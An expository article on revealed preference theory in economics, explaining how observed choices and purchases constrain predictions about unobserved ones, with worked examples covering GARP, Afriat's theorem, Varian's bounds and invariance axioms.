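# Recovering preferences from behaviour: what observed choices reveal about unobserved ones

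## The observer's problem

Revealed preference theory is a branch of economics that works out what people prefer from what they choose. It starts from choice data, a record of what somebody chose and which options were available at the time. An observer usually wants to know about choices outside the record. A retailer wants to know what customers would buy at prices it has never charged, and a finance ministry wants to know how households would react to a tax that does not exist yet. The record alone cannot answer these questions, so the observer has to add assumptions about how one choice relates to another, and different assumptions lead to different predictions.

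### Three lunches and a fourth

Suppose a canteen serves soup, salad, curry and sandwiches, though never all on the same day. An observer watches one customer, Ana, for three days.

| Day | On offer | Ana takes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | soup, salad | soup |
| Tuesday | salad, curry | salad |
| Wednesday | soup, sandwich | soup |

The observer wants to know what Ana would choose on a day when the canteen serves soup and curry, and on a day when it serves salad and sandwiches.

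In economics, a preference is a complete and transitive ranking of all the options, with ties allowed. Completeness means that for any two lunches, Ana ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity means that if she ranks soup at least as high as salad, and salad at least as high as curry, then she ranks soup at least as high as curry. A revealed preference is a comparison that the observer infers from a choice, namely that Ana ranks the lunch she took at least as high as an available lunch she left. Suppose for now that she leaves a lunch only when she likes it strictly less than the one she takes. The observer can then infer three strict comparisons from her three days of choices: soup over salad, salad over curry, and soup over sandwich.

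A preference rationalises the data if it agrees with every one of these comparisons, strict ones included. Four options admit 75 different preferences, counting those with ties. Five of them rationalise Ana's choices:

- soup, sandwich, salad, curry
- soup, then salad and sandwich tied, then curry
- soup, salad, sandwich, curry
- soup, salad, then curry and sandwich tied
- soup, salad, curry, sandwich

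All five preferences rank soup above curry, a pair Ana never faced. "Soup over curry" is therefore a counterfactual prediction, meaning a comparison that is absent from the data but on which every admissible rationalising preference agrees. If the observer adds further axioms, these rule out some preferences as inadmissible. The five disagree about salad and sandwiches, so the observer has no prediction for that pair. Making one would require something beyond Ana's choices and the assumption that she has a ranking.

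The same assumption can also fail. If the canteen offers soup and curry on Thursday and Ana takes curry, no preference fits her choices on all four days.

### Preferences and utility functions

Economists often work with a utility function, which assigns a number to each option. The function represents a person's preference if one option's number is at least as high as another's exactly when the person ranks the first at least as high as the second. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent the last ranking on the list, and so do 1,000, 3, 2 and −7, because only the order of the numbers matters. Ana's record therefore can't support the claim that she likes soup twice as much as salad.

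Every utility function generates a preference, because numbers are ordered. When there are finitely many options, every complete and transitive preference can also be represented by a utility function, which scores each option by the number of options that rank no higher than it. When options vary continuously, such a function may not exist. For example, a tenant might rank flats by quietness and consider size only when two flats are equally quiet. This ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it. Each level of quietness would need its own interval of numbers, from the score of the smallest flat to the score of the largest, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels of quietness and only countably many fractions.

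For this reason, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, call the search for a rationalising preference a more modest objective than the search for a rationalising utility function. An observer needs only the ranking to predict a choice between two options.

A ranking inferred from someone's choices need not match what is good for them. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) separate behavioural preferences, which describe choices, from mental preferences, which describe a person's attitude to the options. Their extreme case is a person who, through some fault in the "operating system", always picks whatever brings the least happiness. A ranking can describe this person's choices perfectly well, but it is the reverse of their mental preferences. An observer could still use it to predict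 what the person will choose, but one who used it to make the person better off would have the options in reverse order.

### From a choice to a comparison

An observer who sees Ana take the soup can conclude that she ranks it at least as high as salad only if the observer knows that salad was available. A canteen menu shows what was available, but in a market the observer usually has to infer what the buyer could afford, because prices and purchases are visible and the buyer's budget rarely is. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (Caradonna and Chambers, 2025) describes the standard solution, which is to assume that the buyer spends the whole budget, so that the budget equals the cost of the purchase.

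Suppose bread and cheese each cost one coin a portion, and the shop cuts portions to any size. Ben buys five portions of each. If the ten coins he spent were his whole budget, he could have bought any combination costing ten coins or less. Six portions of bread and four of cheese also cost ten, so Ben ranks his own purchase at least as high as that. Six of bread and three of cheese cost only nine, and here the observer can conclude more by assuming what economists call local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle of goods there is another that the buyer likes better. Some bundle very near six-and-three is then better than six-and-three and still costs less than ten coins. Ben ranks his purchase at least as high as that nearby bundle, so he ranks it strictly above six-and-three.

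To know what was available, the observer must also describe the options as the chooser sees them. In an example from Rubinstein and Salant, somebody receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order, and picks A. The observer concludes that this person prefers candidate A, but the person never read the files and prefers whichever one is on top. If the order were reversed, the observer's prediction would fail, even though the person has a stable ranking of "top" over "bottom". Rubinstein and Salant propose recording additional information, such as the order in which the alternatives appeared, whenever the observer can see it. Combining comparisons from different days into one ranking also assumes that the ranking did not change in between.

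The observer also can't distinguish a preference from a tie by seeing a single choice. Ana may have taken soup on Monday because she likes it better than salad, or because she likes both equally and the soup was nearer. Caradonna and Chambers set out two conventions for handling ties.

Under one convention, the observer takes the record to show all of the person's joint favourites from each set of options. If soup and salad were Ana's joint favourites, the record would list both, so any available lunch missing from the list must be strictly worse. The economist Marcel Richter treated choice this way in the 1960s. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, interpret the recorded set in Richter's framework as everything the person has ever chosen from those options. This suggests that justifying the convention in practice would require watching the person choose from the same menu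 many more times than three days in a canteen allow.

The other convention treats the recorded choice as one of possibly several favourites. The chosen option then ranks at least as high as the others, but inferring a strict preference requires something more, typically the assumption that more of every good is better than less.

The choice between these conventions changes what the observer can predict. If unchosen lunches must be strictly worse than the chosen one, five preferences rationalise Ana's three days. If they may be tied with it, sixteen do. All sixteen rank soup at least as high as curry, but some have the two tied, so the observer can no longer rule out that Ana takes the curry. Taking it on Thursday would no longer contradict her earlier choices. It would leave two preferences, both with soup, salad and curry tied, one with the sandwich level with them and the other with it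 below.

### Why some restriction is always needed

One of the sixteen is the preference that ranks all four lunches equally. It would fit any other record just as well, because a person who is indifferent between all the options may choose any of them. Dziewulski and colleagues note that total indifference, represented by a utility function that gives every bundle the same number, also rationalises every dataset of purchases. They conclude that, without further restrictions, the hypothesis that people maximise a preference has no testable implications.

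This limits prediction as well as testing. As long as total indifference is an admissible preference, the observer can never predict a strict comparison, and so can never say that somebody would refuse an option. To exclude it, the observer has to assume something that makes some comparisons strict. In the canteen, it is enough to treat unchosen options as worse, once Ana leaves something on the counter. For purchases, local non-satiation is enough, because it requires every bundle to have a better one nearby, and under total indifference no bundle is better than another. In Quah and Tang's notation, the observer starts with two lists, one of weak comparisons and one of strict ones, and either may contain comparisons that come from an assumption instead of a choice.

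Such restrictions are assumptions about the person that the observer has not inferred from the choices. They are usually mild. It is hard to object, for example, to the assumption that a shopper would like a little more of something.

### From Samuelson to Varian

The theory grew out of a long effort to tie economics to things an observer can see. Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* that the economists of the 1870s thought of utility as a quantity of felt pleasure and pain. By the middle of the twentieth century, their successors still assumed that people maximise utility, but treated it only as a ranking of better and worse. That ranking was still in the buyer's head. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from choices instead, originally aiming to do without mental states altogether. Hands argues that economists never agreed on the exact empirical content of any of these approaches.

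Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference concerns two bundles at a time. In *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain that a buyer who reveals a preference for one bundle over another should not reveal the opposite on some other occasion. In 1950 Houthakker objected that existing versions of the approach could not determine whether a utility function describes a consumer's preferences, except in the unrealistic case of only two goods. The strong axiom solved this problem by ruling out cycles of any length. For example, a buyer may not reveal a preference for soup over salad, salad over curry, and curry over soup.

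Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the observer knows the buyer's entire demand function, meaning what the buyer would purchase at every combination of prices and income, which leaves little to predict. Two papers in the 1960s brought the theory closer to the case of an observer with a limited record. Richter's *Revealed Preference Theory* (1966) covers choices from any kind of option set, with or without prices. In 1967, Sydney Afriat considered a finite list of purchases and found the exact condition under which a utility function can account for it, now known as the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

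Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, turned these results into a practical method with three tasks. The first is to test whether the data are consistent with maximisation, which for Ana means whether any preference rationalises her choices. The second is to recover the preference as far as the data allow, which for Ana yields the list of five. The third is to predict choices in situations the observer has not seen. If the canteen one day serves all four lunches, the observer can predict that Ana will choose soup without knowing which of the five preferences is hers, because all five rank soup first.

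### Doing without a formula

"Nonparametric" in Varian's title means that the observer does not assume a formula for the utility function. The observer could instead choose a formula with a few unknown constants, estimate the constants from the data, and use the fitted formula to work out every other comparison. This parametric method is convenient and always gives an answer.

An observer's prediction can come from the formula they chose rather than from the behaviour they observed. Suppose Ben spends ten coins on five portions of bread and five of cheese, at one coin each. One formula that fits this purchase multiplies the two amounts, since no other way of spending ten coins gives a product as high as 25. Another takes the smaller of the two amounts, which would suit somebody who eats bread and cheese only together and in equal parts, and it fits equally well. If Ben then had to choose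 between nine portions of bread with two of cheese and four portions of each, the product formula predicts that he would take the nine and two (18 against 16), while the other predicts the four and four (4 against 2). An observer who had settled on either formula would have made a confident prediction, although Ben's purchase gives no reason to prefer one formula to the other. The nonparametric observer reports that the data leave this comparison open.

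Formulas also make the tests harder to interpret. If a buyer's choices don't fit a formula, the buyer may be inconsistent or may have a consistent preference of a different form. Caradonna and Chambers warn more generally that models that impose the wrong restrictions on preferences can produce unrealistic or plainly incorrect predictions.

Varian's observer, who assumes no formula for preferences, cannot infer how a person ranks many pairs of options that a parametric model would rank. An intermediate approach is to assume a general property of the ranking without specifying a function. Caradonna and Chambers study invariance axioms, which require a ranking to stay the same when both options undergo the same change, such as an equal delay. Each axiom rules out some otherwise admissible preferences and may add predictions, but it may not hold for the person in question.

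## What consistency alone predicts

The observer could predict that Ana would choose soup over curry because her choices rank soup above salad and salad above curry. No such chain links the sandwich to salad or curry, so the observer can't predict how she would choose between the sandwich and either of them. If the observer assumes only that her ranking is complete and transitive, such chains are the only basis for predictions.

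### Chains of comparisons

The transitive closure of a set of comparisons is all the comparisons that follow from joining them end to end. The prediction about soup and curry took two steps, but in a longer record it might take a hundred to connect two options. The result is weak ("at least as high as") if every step is weak, and strict if any step in the chain is strict.

If Ana had also taken curry over soup, the chain would have formed a loop and ranked soup strictly above itself, which no preference can do. Richter showed that any record without such a loop has a rationalising preference. Caradonna and Chambers recover his result as the special case of theirs in which the observer imposes no invariance axiom. They note that the transitive closure then contains every restriction that the data place on unobserved comparisons.

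If no chain connects two options, the record leaves their ranking open. Suppose we add "sandwich over salad" to Ana's record. This would create a loop only if a chain already ran from salad to the sandwich, and none does, so some preference rationalises the enlarged record. The same argument works for "salad over sandwich", so the original record is consistent with either ranking.

Dushnik and Miller (1941) had proved the underlying theorem as pure mathematics in *Partially Ordered Sets*, a quarter of a century before Richter. They define a partial order as a list of strict comparisons that contains no reversals and includes everything that follows from it by chaining. A linear order also ranks every pair. The theorem is that a partial order consists of exactly the comparisons shared by all the linear orders that extend it. The main step, which they credit to Edward Szpilrajn, is that if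 a partial order doesn't rank two options, it can be extended to a linear order that ranks them either way. This step holds for infinite sets of options as well as finite ones.

Dushnik and Miller also asked how many linear orders it takes to recover a partial order. For Ana, two are enough. "Soup, sandwich, salad, curry" and "soup, salad, curry, sandwich" agree on her three observed comparisons, on soup over curry, and on nothing else. But for every number, they constructed a partial order that needs that many linear orders. An observer who fits a few plausible rankings to a record and reports whatever they agree on may therefore make predictions that the record doesn't support.

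The number of predictions also depends on how the observed comparisons are arranged. Ten lunches make 45 pairs. Nine strict comparisons in a line (the first lunch over the second, the second over the third, and so on) determine all 45, but nine comparisons between one favourite and each of the other lunches determine only those nine. Somebody who picks a favourite from a full menu of ten reveals only comparisons of the second kind.

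### Testing a list of purchases

We can learn more from purchases than from lunch choices, because a buyer turns down every other bundle the same money could have bought. Suppose Carla buys blue and yellow paint by the litre. On Monday, blue costs one coin a litre and yellow costs two, and she buys four litres of blue and one of yellow. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and she buys one litre of blue and four of yellow. She spends six coins each day. Writing blue first, she buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 4) at prices (2, 1).

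The generalised axiom of revealed preference, GARP, applies the rule against loops to purchases. The comparisons come from costs, as they did for Ben's bread and cheese, and are strict when the other bundle was cheaper. GARP forbids any chain of these comparisons that leads from a purchase back to itself through a strict step. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe Varian's test for it, which has three steps:

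1. For each purchase, work out what every other purchase would have cost at that day's prices, and record a comparison wherever the other would have cost no more.
2. Add every comparison that follows by chaining.
3. For every comparison on the completed list, look at the day on which the buyer took the lower-ranked bundle. If the higher-ranked one was strictly cheaper that day, the data violate GARP.

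Carla passes easily. Each of her purchases would have cost nine coins at the other day's prices, so step 1 yields no comparison between them.

The second step matters for records like the next one, in which Dev buys apples, bread and cheese on three days.

| Day | Prices | Dev buys | Cost of Monday's bundle | Cost of Tuesday's bundle | Cost of Wednesday's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
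| Tuesday | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 0) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Wednesday | (1, 2, 1) | (0, 1, 2) | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Dev ranks Monday's bundle above Tuesday's, Tuesday's above Wednesday's, and Wednesday's above Monday's. No two of his purchases contradict each other directly. But chaining the first two rankings puts Monday's bundle above Wednesday's, and the check in step 3 shows that Dev bought Wednesday's bundle when Monday's was a coin cheaper. No locally non-satiated preference rationalises all three purchases.

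### Afriat's theorem

A buyer who maximises a locally non-satiated preference always satisfies GARP, because a violation would mean ranking a bundle strictly above itself. Afriat's theorem adds the much less obvious converse that every finite list of purchases satisfying GARP has a utility function that rationalises it. This function can be chosen to be continuous, strictly increasing and concave. Concavity means that a mixture of two bundles has a utility at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of their utilities.

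The proof goes through a set of inequalities. As Dziewulski and colleagues set it out, GARP holds exactly when the observer can find a number u and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret uₜ as the utility of purchase t and λₜ as the utility of one more coin on that occasion. Under this interpretation, the inequality means that the utility of bundle s can exceed that of bundle t by no more than the value of the extra coins s would have cost when the buyer chose t. Computers can find suitable numbers quickly, because the inequalities are linear in the unknowns.

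The observer can construct a utility function from these numbers. The score of any bundle x is the smallest value, across all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ × (cost of x at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t). Bundle t scores exactly uₜ, and no bundle that was affordable on occasion t scores higher.

Carla's purchases give only two inequalities. Each purchase would have cost three coins more on the other day, so with 1 for Monday and 2 for Tuesday, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3λ₂. Many values of u and λ satisfy both.

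### Forecasting a third purchase

Suppose that on Wednesday both colours cost one coin a litre and Carla has five coins. If she spends them all, she buys b litres of blue and 5 − b of yellow. The observer can add this hypothetical purchase to the record and check for which values of b the record satisfies GARP.

At Wednesday's prices, Monday's and Tuesday's bundles each cost five coins, so whatever Carla buys on Wednesday ranks at least as high as both. If she buys b litres of blue on Wednesday, her bundle would have cost b + 2(5 − b) = 10 − b coins at Monday's prices. If b is greater than 4, that is less than the six coins she spent on Monday, so Monday's bundle ranks strictly above Wednesday's and completes a forbidden loop. At Tuesday's prices, Wednesday's bundle would have cost 5 + b coins, so if b is less than 1, it completes a loop with Tuesday's bundle. GARP therefore allows any purchase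 with between 1 and 4 litres of blue, and no others.

The remaining freedom comes from Afriat's numbers, since more than one set of them satisfies Carla's two inequalities. Each row of the next table is one such set, and it gives a utility function that rationalises both of her purchases.

| u₁ | λ₁ | u₂ | λ₂ | Forecast for Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (2.5, 2.5) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | (2, 3) |
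| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (4, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | (1, 4) |

An observer who used just one of these functions would have given a single figure for blue paint, but the two purchases support nothing more precise than the range from 1 to 4.

The forecast depends heavily on the budget. Each of the earlier bundles happens to cost exactly five coins at Wednesday's prices. With six coins, GARP excludes only all-blue and all-yellow purchases, and with ten it excludes nothing.

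### Bounds on an indifference curve

An observer may also want to know how Carla ranks bundles she has never bought. An indifference curve joins all the bundles she ranks equal to a given one. A finite record isn't enough to draw the curve, but Varian proposed a way to bound it on each side.

For any bundle x that Carla has not bought, Varian's revealed-worse set contains the bundles that x would strictly outrank, directly or through a chain, at all prices at which she could buy x without violating GARP. His revealed-preferred set contains each bundle that would strictly outrank x in the same way at all prices at which she could buy that bundle without violating GARP. The indifference curve through x has to pass between the two sets, with the edge of the revealed-preferred set as its inner bound and the edge of the revealed-worse set as its outer bound.

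The curve through (0.65, 2.6) is an example. This bundle would have cost 5.85 coins on Monday and 3.90 on Tuesday, so both of Carla's purchases rank strictly above it. The next table compares five other bundles with it, first by Varian's method and then from only Carla's purchases and the assumption that more of both colours is better.

| Bundle | Varian's bounds | Purchases and "more is better" |
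|---|---|---|
| (4.2, 1.1) | better | better |
| (0.5, 2.5) | worse | worse |
| (2.5, 2.5) | better | open |
| (0.1, 2.8) | worse | open |
| (0.3, 5) | open | open |

The bundle (4.2, 1.1) has more of both colours than Monday's purchase, and (0.5, 2.5) has less of both than (0.65, 2.6), so these two cases are easy. The case of (2.5, 2.5) is harder. It is an even mixture of Carla's two purchases, so at any prices it costs the average of what they cost. If she ever bought it, she could also have afforded at least one of them. The mixture would then rank at least as high as that purchase, which ranks strictly above (0.65, 2.6).

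With little data, the two bounds can be far apart. Crawford and De Rock show this for a single purchase, and concede that such cases illustrate a common criticism of the approach, that it rules out too little to be useful. Observing more purchases can bring the bounds closer together.

### An assumption that purchases cannot test

The argument for (2.5, 2.5) applies only if Carla would buy that bundle at some prices. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2017) point out in *Non-parametric bounds for non-convex preferences* that Varian's method assumes this of every bundle. This amounts to assuming that her preference is convex, meaning that a mixture of two bundles always ranks at least as high as the lower-ranked of the two. Varian did not list this assumption when he stated the bounds.

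Suppose Carla has to paint a wall a single colour and wants as much usable paint as possible. She would be equally happy with turquoise, which takes four parts blue to one part yellow, or lime, which takes one part blue to four parts yellow. Turquoise is cheaper to mix at Monday's prices and lime at Tuesday's, so it makes sense for her to buy paint for turquoise on Monday and for lime on Tuesday. Each purchase makes five litres. With 2.5 litres of blue and 2.5 litres of yellow, she could mix only 3.125 litres of either colour. With 0.65 litres of blue and 2.6 litres of yellow, she could mix 3.25 litres of lime. She therefore ranks (0.65, 2.6) above (2.5, 2.5), contrary to Varian's bounds.

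No finite list of Carla's purchases could reveal the mistake. She always satisfies GARP, so by Afriat's theorem a concave utility function rationalises whatever she buys, and every concave utility function represents a convex preference. She will also never buy (2.5, 2.5), because whatever the prices, either (4, 1) or (1, 4) costs no more and makes more usable paint.

Assuming convexity doesn't change predictions of purchases at ordinary prices. The forecast for Wednesday is between 1 and 4 litres of blue with or without it, since a concave utility function also rationalises any third purchase that satisfies GARP. Carla herself would buy (4, 1) or (1, 4), at the ends of the range. Convexity does affect the prediction when she chooses between two particular bundles. Such a choice can also test the assumption. If Carla strictly prefers (0.65, 2.6) to (2.5, 2.5), her preference isn't convex.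 Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that budgets with non-linear prices, such as bulk discounts, make convexity testable too.

The problem also arises in investing. Halevy and colleagues describe an investor who divides money between two assets, each of which pays out in only one of two equally likely states of the world. At one set of prices, the investor buys a portfolio that pays 0.124 in the first state and 2.222 in the second. At another, the investor buys one that pays 3.850 and 0.094. The bounds then rank a safe portfolio that pays 1.39 in both states above a risky one that pays 0.39 or 1.806. But this investor is "elation seeking", meaning that the better outcome gets extra weight. The investor's utility is the square root of the higher payment plus a quarter of the square root of the lower one. This utility function rationalises both purchases, and it gives the risky portfolio a utility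 of about 1.50 and the safe one about 1.47. An adviser who trusted the bounds would therefore move the investor into the safe portfolio, even though the investor prefers the risky one.

Halevy and colleagues recommend the looser bounds in the last column of the table, which rest only on purchases, the assumption that more of every good is better, and chains that combine the two. Local non-satiation would be too weak because it guarantees a better bundle nearby without indicating in which direction. The looser bounds leave more pairs of bundles unranked, which Halevy and colleagues accept because non-convex preferences are common where people face risk or care about what others receive. Convexity seems a much safer assumption for a household's weekly food shopping.

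### Narrowing the bounds with household data

GARP excludes little when budgets differ a lot in size, as in Carla's forecast with six coins, where it excluded only the two extremes. Suppose the observer learns that with seven coins she would have bought (5, 1) at Monday's prices and (1, 5) at Tuesday's. Each of these bundles costs six coins when both colours cost one coin a litre. GARP then allows only purchases with between 1 and 5 litres of blue.

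Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2008), in *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, found a way to get this kind of information from household surveys. They used the British Family Expenditure Survey from 1975 to 1999 and grouped purchases into food, other non-durable goods, and services. Within a single year, households face roughly the same prices but have very different amounts to spend, so they could estimate how purchases at that year's prices vary with total spending, a relationship known as an Engel curve, without assuming a formula for the utility function.

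To forecast purchases at new prices and a new budget, they took from each year's curve the bundle that would cost exactly the new budget at the new prices. For Carla, these were (5, 1) and (1, 5). With 25 years of data, there can be as many as 25 such bundles, and the forecast has to be consistent with all of them. The "best" in the title means that no tighter bounds follow from the same curves without further assumptions. Crawford and De Rock write that combining Engel curves with revealed preference in this way can "dramatically tighten" the bounds.

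The additional information depends on another assumption. The survey interviews different households each year, so researchers can't observe what a poor household would buy if it were rich. The method therefore treats the average purchases of poorer and richer households as the choices of one consumer with different budgets. If rich and poor households have different tastes, the estimated curve may not describe any actual household.

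*Bounding counterfactual demand with unobserved heterogeneity and endogenous expenditures* (Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, 2017) also uses repeated surveys of different households, but lets preferences differ between consumers without restriction. Its method bounds the distribution of purchases across the population, and requires only that each consumer satisfy the weak axiom, which rules out direct reversals between two bundles.

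### Options that come in whole units

Many choices are between separate options, such as cars or health plans, which a buyer can't divide or mix. Dziewulski and colleagues report that a buyer who maximises utility can violate GARP if every good comes only in whole units. This is because a cheaper bundle need not be strictly worse than the chosen one when the money left over is too little to buy anything else. The problem disappears if the buyer can spend that money on at least one divisible good, even one that the observer doesn't see.

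In *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, Banzhaf (2026) applies revealed preference to choices between discrete options, treating the money a household keeps as the divisible good. The data come from a survey of people in the Southern Appalachian Mountains, where acid precipitation has damaged the ecosystem. Each respondent chose several times from menus of programmes that would improve streams, forests and bird populations by different amounts and at different prices. If a household chooses a programme over doing nothing at $60 but not at $100, the programme is worth between $60 and $100 to it. Choices between programmes give further inequalities, and together they put bounds on the value of a combination of improvements that was never on a menu.

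Banzhaf finds that the average household would pay between $44 and $210 for a given set of improvements. A mixed logit, a standard model that assumes a formula for utility and adds a random error to the value of each option, gives $49 for the same set. The two results are compatible, but if the improvements cost $100 per household, the logit estimate implies that they aren't worth it, while Banzhaf's bounds allow either answer.

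The two approaches also differ in how much they attribute to chance. Banzhaf's method needs no error term for 97% of the observations, and for 88% of households it needs none for any of the options they faced. The average error is worth about $0.75, compared with about $75 in the mixed logit. Having few errors is partly to be expected, because the method looks for the smallest errors that can explain the choices. A respondent who answers only a few questions also has few opportunities to be inconsistent, and Banzhaf expects violations of GARP in most datasets large enough to be useful.

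Even these wide bounds depend on more than consistency. Banzhaf assumes that utility rises with money, that it never falls with an improvement, and that preferences are convex. When options are discrete, Afriat's theorem no longer guarantees that convexity adds no further restriction. Assuming convexity can therefore rule out utility functions that would otherwise fit the respondents' choices, and may account for some of the narrowing.

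## How an invariance axiom extends the data

If both colours of paint cost one coin a litre and Carla has ten coins, her two earlier purchases do not restrict how she will divide the money. An observer who wants a narrower forecast has to assume some regularity in her tastes. For example, the observer might assume that she mixes the same greens for large jobs as for small ones, so that a forecast for five coins also gives a forecast for ten. Invariance axioms express regularities of this kind without specifying a formula for utility.

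### The axioms and their transformations

A transformation turns each option into another option. "Deliver it three days later" is a transformation of deliveries, and "double every quantity" is a transformation of bundles. An invariance axiom names a family of transformations and requires, for every transformation f in the family and all options x and y, that

- if x ranks at least as high as y, then f(x) ranks at least as high as f(y), and
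- if x ranks strictly above y, then f(x) ranks strictly above f(y).

Because a preference is complete, the observer can also reason backwards. If f(x) ranks at least as high as f(y), then x ranks at least as high as y. Otherwise y would rank strictly above x, so f(y) would rank strictly above f(x). An observer who assumes that a common delay doesn't change how two options rank can therefore remove such a delay as well as add one.

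Caradonna and Chambers show that many of the standard axioms of economics have this form. The main ones are in the next table.

| Axiom | Options | Change to both options | Do the changes commute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homotheticity | bundles of goods | multiply all quantities by the same λ > 0 | yes |
| Quasilinearity | bundles that include a numeraire | add the same amount α ≥ 0 of the numeraire | yes |
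| Stationarity | a prize z at date t | replace (z, t) with (z, t + d), for the same d ≥ 0 | yes |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | gambles over money | add the same sure amount to every outcome | yes |
| Constant relative risk aversion | gambles over money | multiply every outcome by the same λ > 0 | yes |
| Independence | lotteries | replace p with αp + (1 − α)r, for the same lottery r and the same α between 0 and 1 (α > 0) | no |
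| Separability | bundles with some components in common | replace the common components with other common ones | no |
| Savage's P2 | plans with the same results unless some event E happens | replace the common results with other common ones | no |

Under independence, someone who prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo also prefers a 50% chance of Rome to a 50% chance of Oslo, if the other 50% brings the same prize in both lotteries. Under separability, someone who ranks tea with toast above coffee with toast also ranks tea with cake above coffee with cake. P2, from Leonard Savage's theory of decisions under uncertainty, applies the same idea to plans. If two plans lead to the same result whenever it stays dry, their ranking depends only on their results when it rains.

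Two transformations commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. For example, delaying a parcel by two days and then by three has the same effect as delaying it by three and then by two. Mixing lotteries may not commute. If somebody mixes a lottery half and half with r, and then mixes the result half and half with s, the final lottery contains a quarter of r and half of s, whereas the reverse order gives half of r and a quarter of s.

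Some common assumptions are not invariance axioms. "More is better" compares a bundle with a larger one instead of changing two bundles in the same way. The observer can still use it by adding its comparisons to those in the data. Convexity is harder to include. It implies that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two, but the observer may not know which one is worse, and so may not know which comparison to add.

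### Socks and wine

Caradonna and Chambers illustrate stationarity with a customer who chooses between a pair of argyle socks and a bottle of wine, to be delivered on various days. The customer makes three choices, all of them strict:

- wine today over socks today
- socks tomorrow over wine in two days
- socks in two days over wine tomorrow

No dated prize appears twice on this list, so the comparisons don't even form a chain, let alone a loop. Many preferences rationalise them.

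None of those preferences is stationary. A stationary customer who takes wine over socks today must also rank wine over socks when both come tomorrow, when both come in two days, and so on. Caradonna and Chambers call these further comparisons the knock-on effects of the choice. Two of them complete a loop with the other choices:

| Comparison | Source |
|---|---|
| wine tomorrow over socks tomorrow | knock-on effect of today's choice, one day later |
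| socks tomorrow over wine in two days | observed |
| wine in two days over socks in two days | knock-on effect of today's choice, two days later |
| socks in two days over wine tomorrow | observed |

The invariant closure of the data consists of all observed comparisons and all their knock-on effects. For this customer, it contains the three choices at every possible delay, so it is infinite but easy to describe. The observer has to construct it only once, because two delays add up to a longer delay, and so delaying a knock-on effect gives another knock-on effect of the same choice.

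### When the absence of a loop is enough

If the invariant closure of the data contains a loop with a strict step, no invariant preference can rationalise the data. Caradonna and Chambers prove that when all the transformations commute, some invariant preference rationalises the data whenever the closure contains no such loop. The theorem holds for any kind of option and any record of comparisons, and it doesn't require continuity.

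An observer could try to build a ranking by filling in one missing comparison at a time, along with the other comparisons that follow from it. The observer cannot continue if, for some pair of options, either ranking would complete a loop. The theorem depends on showing that, when the transformations commute, this can happen only if the invariant closure already had a loop.

Take another customer, who makes the same two choices of socks but has not yet chosen between the prizes today. If this customer ranked wine at least as high as socks on the same day, those choices would again complete the loop in the table. Now add two choices of wine: wine in three days over socks in five, and wine in five days over socks in three. By the same argument, the customer can't rank socks at least as high as wine on the same day either. The observer is stuck, but the invariant closure of the four choices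 already contains a loop:

| Comparison | Source |
|---|---|
| socks in 6 days over wine in 7 | socks in 1 over wine in 2, delayed by 5 |
| wine in 7 days over socks in 5 | wine in 5 over socks in 3, delayed by 2 |
| socks in 5 days over wine in 4 | socks in 2 over wine in 1, delayed by 3 |
| wine in 4 days over socks in 6 | wine in 3 over socks in 5, delayed by 1 |

Each choice of socks has been pushed back by a date from the choices of wine, and each choice of wine by a date from the choices of socks. The dates match because delays commute (1 + 5 equals 5 + 1). Caradonna and Chambers' proof combines the two sets of obstacles in this way for any commuting family. With infinitely many options, a standard argument from set theory then extends the ranking to all of them, much as in the theorem Richter relied on.

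### Betting on five horses

An observer can sometimes use the theorem for an assumption that is not an invariance axiom, by enlarging the set of options. Suppose a bettor makes four judgements about a race between five horses:

- the winner is more likely to be 2, 3 or 5 than 1 or 4
- the winner is more likely to be 1 or 5 than 2 or 3
- the winner is more likely to be 3 or 4 than 2 or 5
- the winner is more likely to be 2 than 3 or 5

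The observer wants to know whether any set of probabilities for the five horses fits these judgements. Bruno de Finetti had conjectured that a complete ranking of events always fits some set of probabilities if it meets a few basic conditions, chiefly that adding the same horse to two groups leaves their ranking unchanged. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved the conjecture with a ranking that includes the four judgements above.

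Caradonna and Chambers' method finds the problem by looking for a loop. Each group of horses is treated as a set of betting tickets, each of which pays one coin if its horse wins. The bettor can hold several tickets on the same horse, or owe some. The transformations add the same tickets to two holdings, and they commute. A bettor with tickets on horses 1 and 4 would rather hold 2, 3 and 5. The bettor would then rather swap 2 and 3 for 1 and 5, which leaves one ticket on 1 and two on 5. The next preferred swap is 2 and 5 for 3 and 4, which leaves the bettor holding 1, 3, 4 and 5 and owing a ticket on 2. Finally, the bettor prefers to swap 3 and 5 for 2, which leaves 1 and 4. Every swap was a strict improvement, but the bettor is back at the original holding, so no probabilities fit these preferences.

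The same method works when the bettor has compared only some of the groups. The observer adds the comparisons that must hold under any probabilities, for instance that a group is at least as likely to contain the winner as any smaller group inside it. Caradonna and Chambers extend the data in a similar way to test whether a preference is additively separable, meaning that a bundle's utility is the sum of separate utilities for its components.

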